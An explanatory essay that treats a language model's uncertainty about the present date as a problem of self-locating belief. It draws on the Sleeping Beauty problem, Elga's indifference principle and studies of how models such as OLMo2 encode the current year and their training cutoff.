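# Language models' uncertainty about the present date as a problem of self-locating belief

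## A model that is not told the date, and the Sleeping Beauty problem

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a huge body of existing writing well. That writing stops at some date. People start using the model later, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks, and can keep using it for years. The program has no clock, and often nothing available to it states the current date. How confident should the model be in each of the dates on which it might be running?

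Beliefs about the present date are self-locating, the term philosophers use for beliefs about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. Since 2000, much of the writing about such beliefs has focused on the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing which day it is. Her position closely resembles that of a running model, though it differs in several important ways. "Belief" is shorthand here for the probabilities that a model's answers state or imply, and the problem is the same whether or not a model has experiences.

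### Running at an unknown time

When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, and every later use applies the same numbers to a new piece of text. That text, called the context, is all the information the model receives for that use, including the user's words, any documents, and any instructions from the operator (the company or programmer who built the model into a product). A run is one conversation or task that a model processes from its own starting text, with no memory of other runs unless that text supplies it. The calculation does not depend on when it is run, so if someone sends an identical context in one March and again in the next, the model computes the same probabilities for the next word, apart from small differences caused by hardware and software.

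Even within one conversation, the text a model receives does not automatically show how much time has passed between messages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its API, the interface through which customers' software reaches the models, as stateless by default, meaning that the software resends the whole conversation with each new message. If a user leaves after the second message and returns a week later, the text does not show the gap unless someone has added it.

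Training teaches a model about the world only up to its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff is gradual. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists both a "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, and the date at which the training data stops. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but the data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

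Months then pass before anyone outside the company can use the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model's training data ends in January 2026, it was released on 9 June 2026, and it will be retired no sooner than 9 June 2027. The first public runs therefore took place more than four months after the data ended, and a run on the last guaranteed day will take place more than sixteen months after. The gap before release varies between models. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, about two months after its data ended. The gap by retirement can be much longer. Claude Opus 3's training data ended in August 2023, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives its retirement date as 5 January 2026, so the model was still in regular service about twenty-eight months after its data ended.

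A run can still have the right date, but only if its input includes it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's web and mobile apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation through a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's first message. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page, prints the instructions in English. One sentence tells the model to answer as a highly informed person in January 2026 would when talking to someone from a later date. The prompt has a placeholder for that later date, which the app's software replaces with the actual date and time. A run in the app is therefore given both the date its knowledge ends and the present date.

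These prompts do not apply to the API. A programmer who builds on it and wants the model to know the date must supply it, and some will forget or see no need. Undated runs are therefore not a representative sample of all runs. They probably come far more often from programmers' own software than from people chatting in an app, so the absence of a date is slight evidence of where the run is taking place.

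### Knowing the whole world and not the time

The standard examples of self-locating belief suggest that not knowing the date is a different kind of ignorance from not knowing who won an election held after the cutoff. In a 1979 essay, the philosopher John Perry describes pushing his cart round a supermarket along a trail of sugar, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he is making a mess. Finally he realises that he is that shopper. *Self-Locating Beliefs* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) explains that Perry believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. If he had forgotten his own name, he could even have believed that John Perry was making a mess and still have kept walking. The belief that made him stop and see to his cart was one he could express only with the word "I".

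Perry also gives a similar example about time. A professor wants to be punctual for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office. Then he suddenly gets up, because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. His belief that it starts at noon has not changed.

In the same year, David Lewis took the idea to its extreme by imagining two gods who know every truth about their world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other sits on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. No further fact about the world could help them, since they already know them all. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) calls such puzzles "indexical", meaning that they seem to remain even after someone has specified everything a third person could say about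 the physical world.

Suppose a model were like the gods, and its weights somehow contained a complete and accurate log of every run it will ever have, with the date and opening text of each. If a run opened with unusual text, the model could find the entry and read off the date, but if it opened with only "Hello", the model couldn't tell which entry was the current one. Many runs over hundreds of days would open that way, and the whole log would be equally true on each of those days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that arguments from ignorance tend to need outlandish cases, such as amnesiac twins or mirror-image universes, because an ordinary person nearly always has some description that fits nobody else. It also grants that we may doubt how far to trust our intuitions about such cases. But language models are routinely in this kind of situation, because many of their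 runs open with the same text.

Lewis's remedy was to cut the possibilities finer. A centred world is a complete description of a possible world together with a marked individual and time in it: a triple $(w, t, i)$ of world, time and individual. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and on Lewis's approach a thinker divides credence over centred worlds instead of over worlds. For a model, let $i$ be the run and let $t$ be the moment at which it happens. The world $w$ then includes, among everything else, the model's history of use, a complete account of how many runs take place at each date from training to retirement. The credence that the present falls in 2027 is a sum over all the centred worlds whose marked time lies in that year:

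$$C(\text{now is in 2027}) = \sum_{(w,t,i)\,:\;t \text{ in } 2027} C(w,t,i).$$

The credence in an ordinary fact, such as that the model stays in service for three years, is the sum of the credences in all the centred worlds whose $w$ makes it true, whatever the time or run. The credence in a particular date is a sum over the same probability distribution, so the credence about how long a model will stay in service can affect the credence about today's date, and vice versa.

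According to the encyclopedia, a world, a time and an individual are enough to specify a position, except in clever science-fiction examples. They would not be enough if the individual were the model, meaning the one set of weights, because the same weights process many different contexts at the same instant. Choosing the run as the marked individual also avoids this problem, because a run has one context and one place in the log.

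Not everyone accepts that self-locating beliefs need special treatment. Perry himself did not change the objects of belief, and placed the difference in the state by which a person comes to believe them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in a 2013 book. They treat the messy shopper as a case of the old puzzle about two names for one thing, like someone who believes that Clark Kent is making a mess without realising that Clark Kent is Superman. They explain the differences in behaviour by what people are able to do. For example, a man whose trousers are on fire can drop and roll, but his friend cannot do the rolling for him. It is harder to see how ability explains why the professor gets up when he does, since he could have stood up just as easily at ten to twelve. Little of this dispute matters for calculating credences, which only requires "this run is happening in 2026" and "this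 run is happening in 2027" to be separate possibilities even when the history of use is fully settled. Centred worlds are the usual way to represent this.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, combined ignorance of the time with ignorance about the world. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her twice, on Monday and Tuesday. After each waking, they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. She knows all of this before she falls asleep. When she first wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed Heads?

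The drug resets her beliefs to exactly what they were just before the experiment began. So the Monday and Tuesday wakings seem the same to her, and on waking she has three possibilities to consider.

- Heads, and it is Monday.
- Tails, and it is Monday.
- Tails, and it is Tuesday.

The coin has two sides, so there are only two kinds of world here. The two Tails possibilities belong to the same world and differ only in Beauty's location within it, so listing them separately requires centred worlds.

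Halfers say that Beauty's credence in Heads should be one half, and thirders say one third. Elga argues for one third, and Lewis replied in defence of one half. Much of the disagreement is about whether being awake is, by itself, evidence for the world with more wakings. The problem is older than Elga's article, which credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had come across similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Elga also notes that two game theorists, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, had published a version in 1997 that gave a case for each answer without choosing between them.

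### From Beauty to a run

A waking corresponds to a run of the model. Beauty remembers no earlier waking, and a run has no access to any other run. The system prompt in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025), a Spanish-language page that gives the prompt in English, states that the model retains nothing across chats and does not know what other conversations it might be having. Newer apps make this separation less strict. The prompt for Fable 5 lists features that search past chats or generate a memory from them. What these features recover is like a note the researchers left for Beauty, because it can reach a run only as more text in the context.

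Each waking also starts from the same state. Elga concedes that a drug that restores an earlier state of belief may seem fanciful, but says the puzzle needs only a sleeper who believes in the set-up. A model needs no drug, because its weights are frozen and every run starts from the same numbers. The wakings happen at different times, a day apart for Beauty and up to years apart for a model. The coin corresponds to whatever determines the model's history of use: how popular it becomes, when a successor replaces it, and when the developer switches it off.

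Unlike Beauty's wakings, which come one after another, thousands of a model's runs may happen in the same second. The number of runs on a date depends on how busy the service is, so it is unclear whether a run should spread its credence evenly over days or over runs. The two methods can give different answers, as the case of Fable 5 shows. Willison (2026) reproduces a notice from the system prompt of a later model, Claude Opus 5, according to which Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Credence spread evenly over the days of the first guaranteed year of service would put about 5 per cent on those nineteen days, even though the public could not use the model then. How should belief about the date depend on traffic, if the traffic were known?

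Contexts also differ from run to run, whereas Beauty's two wakings are indistinguishable by design. One user mentions a prime minister, another pastes in an error message from a particular version of some software, and a third just says hello. If the notice that Willison reproduces is genuine, a model that reads it can conclude that the date is no earlier than 1 July 2026. The thought experiment excludes such evidence, so it does not show how a model should revise a starting belief as the conversation supplies clues. It also does not cover deception. Developers test their models, often before release, and a tester can write any date into the context, so the model has to judge how far to trust a date it is given.

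Sleeping Beauty is told the whole protocol beforehand, including the coin toss and the drug, and her problem is still hard. A language model is given no such explanation. An operator may tell it its cutoff and the date, as Anthropic does in its apps. Otherwise it has only what its training text happens to contain about language models in general, and most of that concerns older models, with different gaps between cutoff and release and different periods of use. A model may have learned from this text a reasonable estimate of how long after its cutoff people will be using it, or it may have learned nothing of the kind and respond as though the present were its cutoff date. Researchers can find out which happens by questioning the models.

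Finally, Beauty knows that she will wake either once or twice, with equal chances, but the number of times a model will be run has no such fixed limits. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* mostly lists retirement dates as "not sooner than" a given date. The company promises at least sixty days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but the model's weights are frozen long before that notice is given. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they operate. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, so a model may be run even after its retirement. A run that doesn't know the date is therefore also uncertain about how much the model has been and will be used, and halfers and thirders disagree about whether it should favour the histories that contain more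 runs.

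## What year language models take it to be

A model that isn't told the date still has to treat some year as the present. If a user asks what year it is, the model usually names one. If it is continuing a sentence that begins "In 2024 there", it has to choose a verb such as "was" or "will", which places 2024 in the past or the future. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) measured both kinds of behaviour in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. The two kinds mostly indicate the same year, but they agree less when someone tries to change which year the model treats as the present.

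### Verb tense and direct questions

For what they call the associative task, the researchers use a model's probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). They feed in "In 1950 there", then "In 1951 there", and so on up to 2050, and record the probability of five verbs each time. They count "was" and "were" as past. They group "is", "are" and "will" as present or future, since English also uses the present tense for coming events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". These five verbs take more than 90 per cent of the probability on average. The past forms win for early years and lose for late ones, and the associative current year is the first year at which they lose:

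$$\text{associative current year}=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past})<p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}.$$

The declarative task has a model state the current year in response to ten prompts, some direct ("As of today, what is the year?") and some indirect ("Write a story, starting with the current year."). The researchers average the years from the ten responses and round the result to a whole number, which they use as the declarative current year.

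They ran the associative task on thirteen base models, which have been through only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to continue general text. The associative current year missed the end of the pre-training data by 0.85 years on average. An older method, from Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, missed by 2.71 years on the same models. It compares versions of a dataset from different months and picks the month whose version has the lowest perplexity, meaning the model predicts it best. Verb tense is therefore quite a good way to date a model's training data. Its errors were mostly early, with four of the thirteen models switching tense in the cutoff year itself, eight switching one or two years too early, and only one switching late.

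Six sentence openings other than "there" produced a similar switch. When the researchers put the tense before the year, with pairs such as "The economy was strong in" and "The economy is strong in", the probabilities of both sentences still dropped sharply at the cutoff. Tests that relied on knowledge of events worked much worse. Given "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to an event in 2026, models with a 2023 cutoff still gave the past tense a higher probability. When the researchers asked for the most recent holder of a title or host of an event, base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4 per cent of the time, and a real but older answer 81 per cent.

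Answers to direct questions about the year developed differently during training. The researchers traced them in OLMo2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. After pre-training, the models' declarative current year lay between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and the stage, and they gave their chosen year a probability of only 4 to 6 per cent. In one model, the answers to the ten prompts had a standard deviation of fifteen years. The next phase was supervised fine-tuning, a shorter phase in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant by training it on example requests with good replies. Afterwards, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60 per cent in the smaller model and 52 per cent in the larger. Later phases of training changed little.

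Fine-tuning teaches a model to give one answer however someone words the question, and the years in the fine-tuning data largely decide which answer that is. The researchers separated these two effects by repeating fine-tuning with altered data. First they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data. The resulting model still gave one year consistently, but that year was 2021, with a probability of 19 per cent. Then they trained eight models on data with the years shifted by a fixed amount, ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The answers shifted by the same amount, to within one year in every case.

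OLMo2 gave more than half of its probability to 2023 being the current year. Its pre-training data ends in December 2023, so no member of the public can have used the model during that year.

### Changing the year

Operators normally tell a model the date by writing it into the system prompt. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest OLMo2, with about a billion weights, using the system prompt "The current year is 2023", and then substituted each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The declarative current year matched the prompt exactly in 94.6 per cent of cases, and the associative current year in 1.7 per cent. A version trained without such a prompt gave the right declarative year only 50.7 per cent of the time and was off by almost seven years on average, so the ability to read the date from a prompt comes partly from fine-tuning.

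The 1.7 per cent figure overstates the problem, because most of the 351 target years are absurd as present dates. No operator will tell a model that it is 1900. The associative current year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt, so the model switched tense at 2029 when told that it was 2029, but at 2024 when told that it was 2041. Only twelve target years could therefore have produced an exact match, and about six did (1.7 per cent of 351). Close to the cutoff, where models are in use, the verb agreed with the prompt about half the time, though some of those agreements may be luck.

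The researchers also tried to change what year a model takes it to be by changing its weights. They fine-tuned on shifted data and used two methods of editing a few weights directly, for eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

| What they changed in the one-billion-weight OLMo2 | Declarative current year | Associative current year |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt (351 targets) | exact for 94.6 per cent | exact for 1.7 per cent |
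| Years in the fine-tuning data (8 targets) | within one year of every target | exact for one target, within three years for three |
| Weights, aiming at the direct answer (8 targets) | exact for every target | stays between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weights, aiming at verb tense (8 targets) | stays at 2022 or 2023 | within six years of every target |

Each weight edit changed the year it targeted and left the other almost unchanged. The internal workings differ too. For verb tense, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the larger OLMo2's internal activity, at the position of the year, that largely controls the verb. When they took the value along that direction from a sentence about one year and inserted it while the model processed a sentence about another, the tense usually changed to suit the inserted year. This resembles how models look up facts, with the year as the subject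 and its tense as a stored attribute. For direct questions, they found nothing as regular. When they switched off parts of the network one at a time, the parts that mattered changed with the wording. The most influential position was often the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time.

Results from other models are less consistent. Across nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, the declarative current year exactly matched the year in the system prompt for between 23.1 and 100 per cent of the targets, and the associative current year for between 0.3 and 53.3 per cent. Larger models did not always follow the prompt more often. The Gemma model with 12 billion weights gave the prompted year 98.6 per cent of the time, but the one with 27 billion did so only 29.6 per cent of the time. In two of the smaller models, the verb followed the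 prompt slightly or considerably more often than the direct answer did. The largest Qwen model matched the prompted year for all 351 targets on direct questions and for 187 (53.3 per cent) on tense, so its tense must have followed the prompt well outside the plausible range. A direct answer that readily follows the prompt and a tense that rarely does are therefore more typical of OLMo2 than of language models in general.

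None of these models has more than 27 billion weights, and companies do not release the most widely used models for this kind of inspection. The associative task measures the probability of one next word, and the declarative task records one year per prompt. Neither requires a model to consider how long after its cutoff it is likely to be running and assign probabilities to several years, so a model might do badly on both tasks but still be quite good at making that estimate.

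### Why the learned present sits at the cutoff

Both years land near the cutoff for a reason that has little to do with the design of any particular model. Somebody wrote each training text at some date $w$, and the tense after "In $y$ there" depends on that date. A sentence about 2022 will usually have "will" if its author wrote it in 2020 and "was" if its author wrote it in 2024. Where the surrounding text does not give the date of writing away, the best a model can do is average over the dates at which people wrote about year $y$:

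$$p_y(\text{past})\approx\sum_{w\le c}P(w\mid y)\,P(\text{past}\mid y,w).$$

Here $c$ is the cutoff, and the sum stops there because the training data contains nothing written later. Nearly all texts about years after $c$ were written before those years, while most texts about years long before $c$ were written afterwards. The switch comes where the two kinds of text balance, which would also explain why the thirteen base models tend to err toward earlier years. If the data ends in December 2023, it contains little past-tense writing about 2023 and only twelve months of writing that looks back on 2022.

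OLMo2's training data supports this. The models were pre-trained in two stages, the second on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed the phrase "In [year] there" in samples from each stage. The year at which the more common tense changed was 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the two stages, the associative current year moved from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger.

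A language model's training texts all date from its cutoff $c$ or before, but every public run comes after $c$. Training scores the model only on the earlier period, so it fits the model to the wrong period. If a model began to write as though the present were a year past its cutoff, it would put "was" where its most recent training texts have "is", and training would penalize this as an error and correct it. More data up to the same cutoff, or a larger model, would only fit the model more closely to the dates when the texts were written.

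The vague direct answers that OLMo2 gave before fine-tuning can be explained in the same way. People have written "the year is" in every year the web has existed, so a probability of about 5 per cent for the top guess is reasonable if the question is when somebody wrote such a sentence. Fine-tuning then replaced this wide spread with one confident year at the end of the data. The most frequent year in OLMo2's fine-tuning data was 2023. Developers can put any year they like into their fine-tuning data, as the experiments with shifted years demonstrate, so they could instead train a model to name a year later than its cutoff, or a range of years.

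Even without such training, a model could correct for the gap by starting from its own cutoff, adding the usual delay before release, and allowing for the months or years of use that follow. But it would need to know its cutoff, and many models misstate it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models released up to August 2025 on 1,713 questions about news events of 2021 to 2025. It scored each answer from 0 to 2, identified the dates at which a model's scores suddenly fell, and compared them with the cutoffs stated by the developer and by the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, but OpenAI declares July 2024, and the model's scores fell in September 2023. xAI's Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year before both its declared cutoff and the measured drop.

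These mistakes lean the same way as the verbs, toward an earlier date. Of the 23 models in the comparison whose developers declare a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer, sometimes by only a month, and 6 gave the same date. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-OSS-120B to make cautious claims about its knowledge, or that the model is bad at assessing itself. Another possibility is that it imitates older chatbots in its training text, since September 2021 is the cutoff that OpenAI declares for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A model that estimates the present date by adding a year to September 2021 arrives at September 2022, nearly three years before GPT-OSS-120B came out.

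A model may also have no single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell twice, from an average of 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues think this may reflect separate phases of training. A model with this pattern is less reliable on the last two years before its cutoff than on earlier years, which would make the cutoff seem earlier than it is. Newer models may identify their own cutoffs more accurately.

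### Whether a model has a belief about now

This may not amount to a credence. Simply counting phrases in OLMo2's second-stage data also gives a current year, 2024, and nobody would call those counts a belief.

There is a tempting way to read a credence straight off the verb. Suppose that $p_y(\text{past})$, as a share of the probability on the five verbs, were the model's credence that year $y$ is over. The associative current year would then be the median of its credence about the present, the first year $y$ for which the model thinks it less than even odds that the present is later than $y$. The credence in each single year would follow by subtraction:

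$$C(\text{now is in year }y)=p_{y-1}(\text{past})-p_y(\text{past}).$$

The problem is that the weights $P(w\mid y)$ in the earlier formula change with $y$. People write about an upcoming World Cup year at different times, and in different amounts, than they write about a year with no major event scheduled. The tense probabilities for different years therefore need not come from a single distribution over the present. The differences between them could even be negative, which is impossible for credences.

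The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat belief as a matter of two things, internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act on them. From rival theories of representation they collect five conditions:

- The internal state carries information about the thing it represents.
- It has an effect on what the system does.
- It takes part in something like ordinary reasoning.
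- The relations among such states mirror relations in the world.
- Some process of selection, such as evolution or training, produced it because it carried that information.

They argue that language models satisfy all five in general. The direction that controls verb tense in OLMo2 arguably satisfies most of them. It carries information about whether a year lies before or after the cutoff, swapping it changes the verb, and training favoured it because it improved prediction. The condition about reasoning is much harder to meet. Someone who believed it was 2023 would use that belief both to choose a tense and to answer a question about the year, and would change both the tense and the answer on learning it was 2026. In OLMo2, an edit that changes one does not change the other.

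It is also doubtful that this direction represents the present at all. It encodes something closer to "2019 is a past year", an attribute attached to each year separately. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that Llama 2 models' internal activity orders historical events by date along a line. That ordering does not identify which date is the present. A belief about the present would require a representation of the current date that affects many kinds of behaviour. Changing that representation should change the verb tense the model uses, its answer to a direct question about the date, the age it works out from someone's year of birth, and its guess about whether an election has already happened.

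Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind for "I" in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed the same message in a conversation either as the model's own or as somebody else's. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, internal activity differed between the model's own messages and those attributed to somebody else. Seven of the 13 could also identify which messages were their own. When the researchers overwrote this internal difference in six of those seven, the models stopped identifying the messages as theirs. In some models the edit also changed which role the model played in a guessing game that did not ask about authorship. These results concern authorship and are no evidence about time, but the same design could be used for dates. Researchers could give a model the same conversation under two different dates, look for an internal difference caused by the date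 alone, and see what changes when they edit it. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *What "I" Means, Technically*, asserts that most current models have no internal pointer to "this instance of me, right now", but reports no test. The Stanford results support the part about time for OLMo2, but are less clear for models such as the largest Qwen, whose tense and direct answer both shifted for about half of the target years.

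Suppose OLMo2 is told that it is 2041. It outputs 2041 when asked the year, but completes "In 2030 there" with a verb in the future tense. The direct answer may reflect its belief and the verb may be only a habit, like writing the old year on a form in January. People who do that still know what year it is, since they plan by the right year and correct the form when they notice. The comparison holds only if the model would also plan by 2041 and correct its tense when someone pointed it out, and the Stanford researchers tested neither. If it would not, there may be no fact about which year it believes it to be.

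Goldstein and Levinstein regard this kind of instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. One reply they mention is that a model may have steady beliefs and goals but say things that do not match them. Another is that each session may be a separate agent with its own beliefs. The second reply fits the problem of the date fairly well, since two runs with different contexts have different evidence and should often disagree about when they are happening. It explains why a run that has been told the date and one that has not give different years, but not why a verb and an answer disagree under the same system prompt.

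Goldstein and Levinstein also consider Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change when strong evidence turns up against it. They reply that a model with frozen weights can still revise its beliefs within a session by learning from the text it reads. On this view, the year stored in the weights is more like a standing assumption, and the candidate for a belief is the year a particular run infers from that assumption and the text in its context. They find the evidence that models have stable dispositions to act suggestive but inconclusive. Agents that write and debug software over many steps seem to have beliefs and plans, but users set their goals and each session starts from scratch.

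The theory of self-locating belief can proceed without settling this. Here, a model's credence about the date means the probability that a run would state, or would act on, after reasoning with everything in its context. Acting on it includes searching for newer information before answering, or choosing which year to put in a calendar. Credence in this sense can respond to evidence, belongs to a single run, and affects what users get. But if a small change of wording moves the stated probability from 20 to 60 per cent, the run has a range of answers rather than a single credence. Reasoning may also fail to overcome the year in the weights. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a report by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that a model refused to believe him when he told it the year was 2025.

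## Spreading belief over dates when the history of use is known

Suppose a run ignores the year stored in its weights and works out the date from scratch, knowing the model's whole history of use but not which run in that history it is. No real model has this information, and it is harder to say how a run should divide its belief among dates when that history is unknown. But any answer to the harder problem needs a rule for the case where the history is known.

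### Equal credence for indistinguishable runs

The best-known rule comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from enemies who he knows never mislead anyone. They have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences always match his, so both are now reading the message. The enemies will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

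Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals, at the marked times, are in states that nobody could tell apart from the inside. His principle of indifference is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat as that you are an ordinary person with the same experiences, which Elga calls absurd. Two histories of use with different numbers of runs are different possible worlds, so his principle does not settle how to divide credence between them.

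The principle covers times as well as people. Elga borrows an example from Robert Stalnaker in which O'Leary, locked in the trunk of his car, wakes at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first waking. Elga argues that O'Leary would be wrong to conclude that it is 1:00 because he remembers no earlier waking, since he knows he would have the same apparent memories at 2:00. A model makes the same mistake if it concludes that the date is near its knowledge cutoff because its weights contain nothing later, since that is true in every run, including the last one before retirement.

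Elga supports equal credence with three cases about a man called Al, who knows the arrangements in advance.

- *Duplication*: while Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him. Both wake in states they cannot tell apart.
- *Toss and duplication*: the researchers also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. The result has no effect on the duplication, so Al's credence that he is Al should be the same as in the first case.
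- *Coma*: they toss the coin and duplicate Al, but then wake only one of the two, Al if it lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails.

Write $H$ and $T$ for heads and tails, $A$ for "I am Al" and $D$ for "I am the duplicate". Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking in the second case:

$$P(H)=0.1,\qquad P(H\mid A)=0.1,\qquad P(H\mid HA\text{ or }TD)=0.1.$$

The first holds because Al learns nothing about the coin by waking, and the second because the coin did not affect who he is. Elga uses the coma case to defend the third. Whoever wakes in that case knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or tails and he is the duplicate. According to Elga, this person has learned nothing about the coin, since someone was going to wake in exactly this state whichever way it fell.

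The first two claims make the coin independent of Al's identity. If $a$ is his credence that he is Al, the third claim then becomes

$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a+0.9(1-a)}=0.1,$$

and the only solution is $a=\tfrac12$. Elga adds that the same steps work for O'Leary and the time.

An engineer could set up the coma case with a language model by tossing the coin, which has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and sending the model a fixed text in March if it lands heads or in September if it lands tails. If Elga is right, the run should give March a credence of 10 per cent. If the engineer instead sends the text in both months, each run should give March 50 per cent.

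### From runs to dates

Let $n_d$ be the number of runs on date $d$ that have the same context as the present run. Each of these runs gets the same credence, so the credence in a date is its share of them:

$$C(\text{now is }d)=\frac{n_d}{\sum_{d'}n_{d'}}.$$

If an opening makes up the same share of runs on every date, $n_d$ is proportional to the total number of runs on date $d$. An opening that is more common on some dates than others is further evidence about the date, which has to be accounted for separately.

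Suppose a model is in service for one year, and 1,000 of its runs begin with only "Hello". Of these, 100 occur in the first quarter, 300 in the second, 400 in the third and 200 in the fourth. A run that sees only "Hello" should therefore assign the quarters probabilities of 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent. Spreading belief evenly over calendar time would give each quarter 25 per cent, which is right only if people use the model equally often throughout the year. Claude Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 is an extreme case, since a run that knew it was public and knew about the suspension should assign those days zero probability.

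Elga's principle compares possibilities that specify every detail of the world, but a run lacks information about most of those details. Elga handles this by applying his argument to conditional credences. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, points out that this is not quite enough, because someone who is unsure of a continuous quantity, such as the half-life of a new element, may give every complete possibility a credence of zero. The equalities the principle requires then hold trivially, whatever the person believes about the time. Weatherson therefore formulates a stronger principle that applies directly to less detailed claims, such as "this is the first waking" and "this is the second". The formula for dates needs this stronger principle, although Weatherson rejects both versions.

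Two general principles that disagree about Sleeping Beauty agree here. Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) is to reason as if you were drawn at random from a reference class, a chosen set of observers or moments, within the actual world. If the reference class is the 1,000 "Hello" runs, the chance of drawing one from the third quarter is 400 in 1,000. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a possible world extra weight in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains. If $P(w)$ is the credence in a history $w$ before this weighting, and $N(w)$ is the number of runs in it with the present context, SIA gives

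$$C(w,d)=\frac{P(w)\,N(w)}{\sum_{v}P(v)\,N(v)}\times\frac{n_d(w)}{N(w)}.$$

When only one history is possible, the first fraction is 1 no matter how many runs that history contains, and the answer is again 40 per cent. Similarly, halfers and thirders generally agree that if Beauty learns the coin landed Tails, she should divide her credence equally between Monday and Tuesday.

### What to count

So far each conversation has counted once. But a model writes its replies one token at a time, and each new token normally takes another pass through the network, called a forward pass. Suppose fourth-quarter conversations are four times as long as the others, perhaps because people have started giving the model long programming tasks. Counting tokens instead of conversations then gives the quarters probabilities of 6.25, 18.75, 25 and 50 per cent, so the fourth quarter replaces the third as the most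 likely.

One reason to count tokens is that a centred world includes a marked time as well as an individual, and a longer run contains more times. However, Elga's principle equates only indistinguishable moments, and a run can distinguish its first token from its three-thousandth because it has access to all the preceding text.

Suppose runs in the first three quarters last 1,000 tokens, fourth-quarter runs last 4,000, and nothing else in the text indicates the date. Up to the thousandth token, every run contributes one moment at each position, so the credences are still 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent. After that, only fourth-quarter runs continue, so the model should be certain that it is the fourth quarter. Counting tokens averages these two situations. The first thousand positions hold 62.5 per cent of the year's tokens and later positions hold the rest, so the fourth quarter gets $0.625\times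 20+0.375\times 100=50$ per cent. That figure is right for somebody who picks a token at random from the year's output without seeing its position in the conversation, but the model always has that information during a run.

Forward passes are a worse unit because a provider can reorganise its computing so that the same reply takes more or fewer passes, without changing the information available in the run.

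Larger units are possible too. *The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper about how AI systems understand their own identity, lists six things that a model's "I" might pick out:

- the weights
- a persona, meaning a character that prompting and training produce
- a single conversation
- a "scaffolded system", made up of the model with its tools, prompts and memory
- a lineage of successive models
- all the instances of the same weights running at one time, taken as a collective

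The paper argues that several of these are coherent ways to draw the boundary, and that many models follow cues from the user. It reports that telling a model to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. It also suggests that an AI may have no true identity that holds in every context.

The choice of what to count affects the estimated date. There is one set of weights throughout the year and one collective at any moment when the model is running, so counting either suggests an even spread over time. Scaffolded systems often start several runs for one task. If each fourth-quarter task took two runs and every earlier task took one, counting tasks instead of runs would halve the fourth quarter's contribution.

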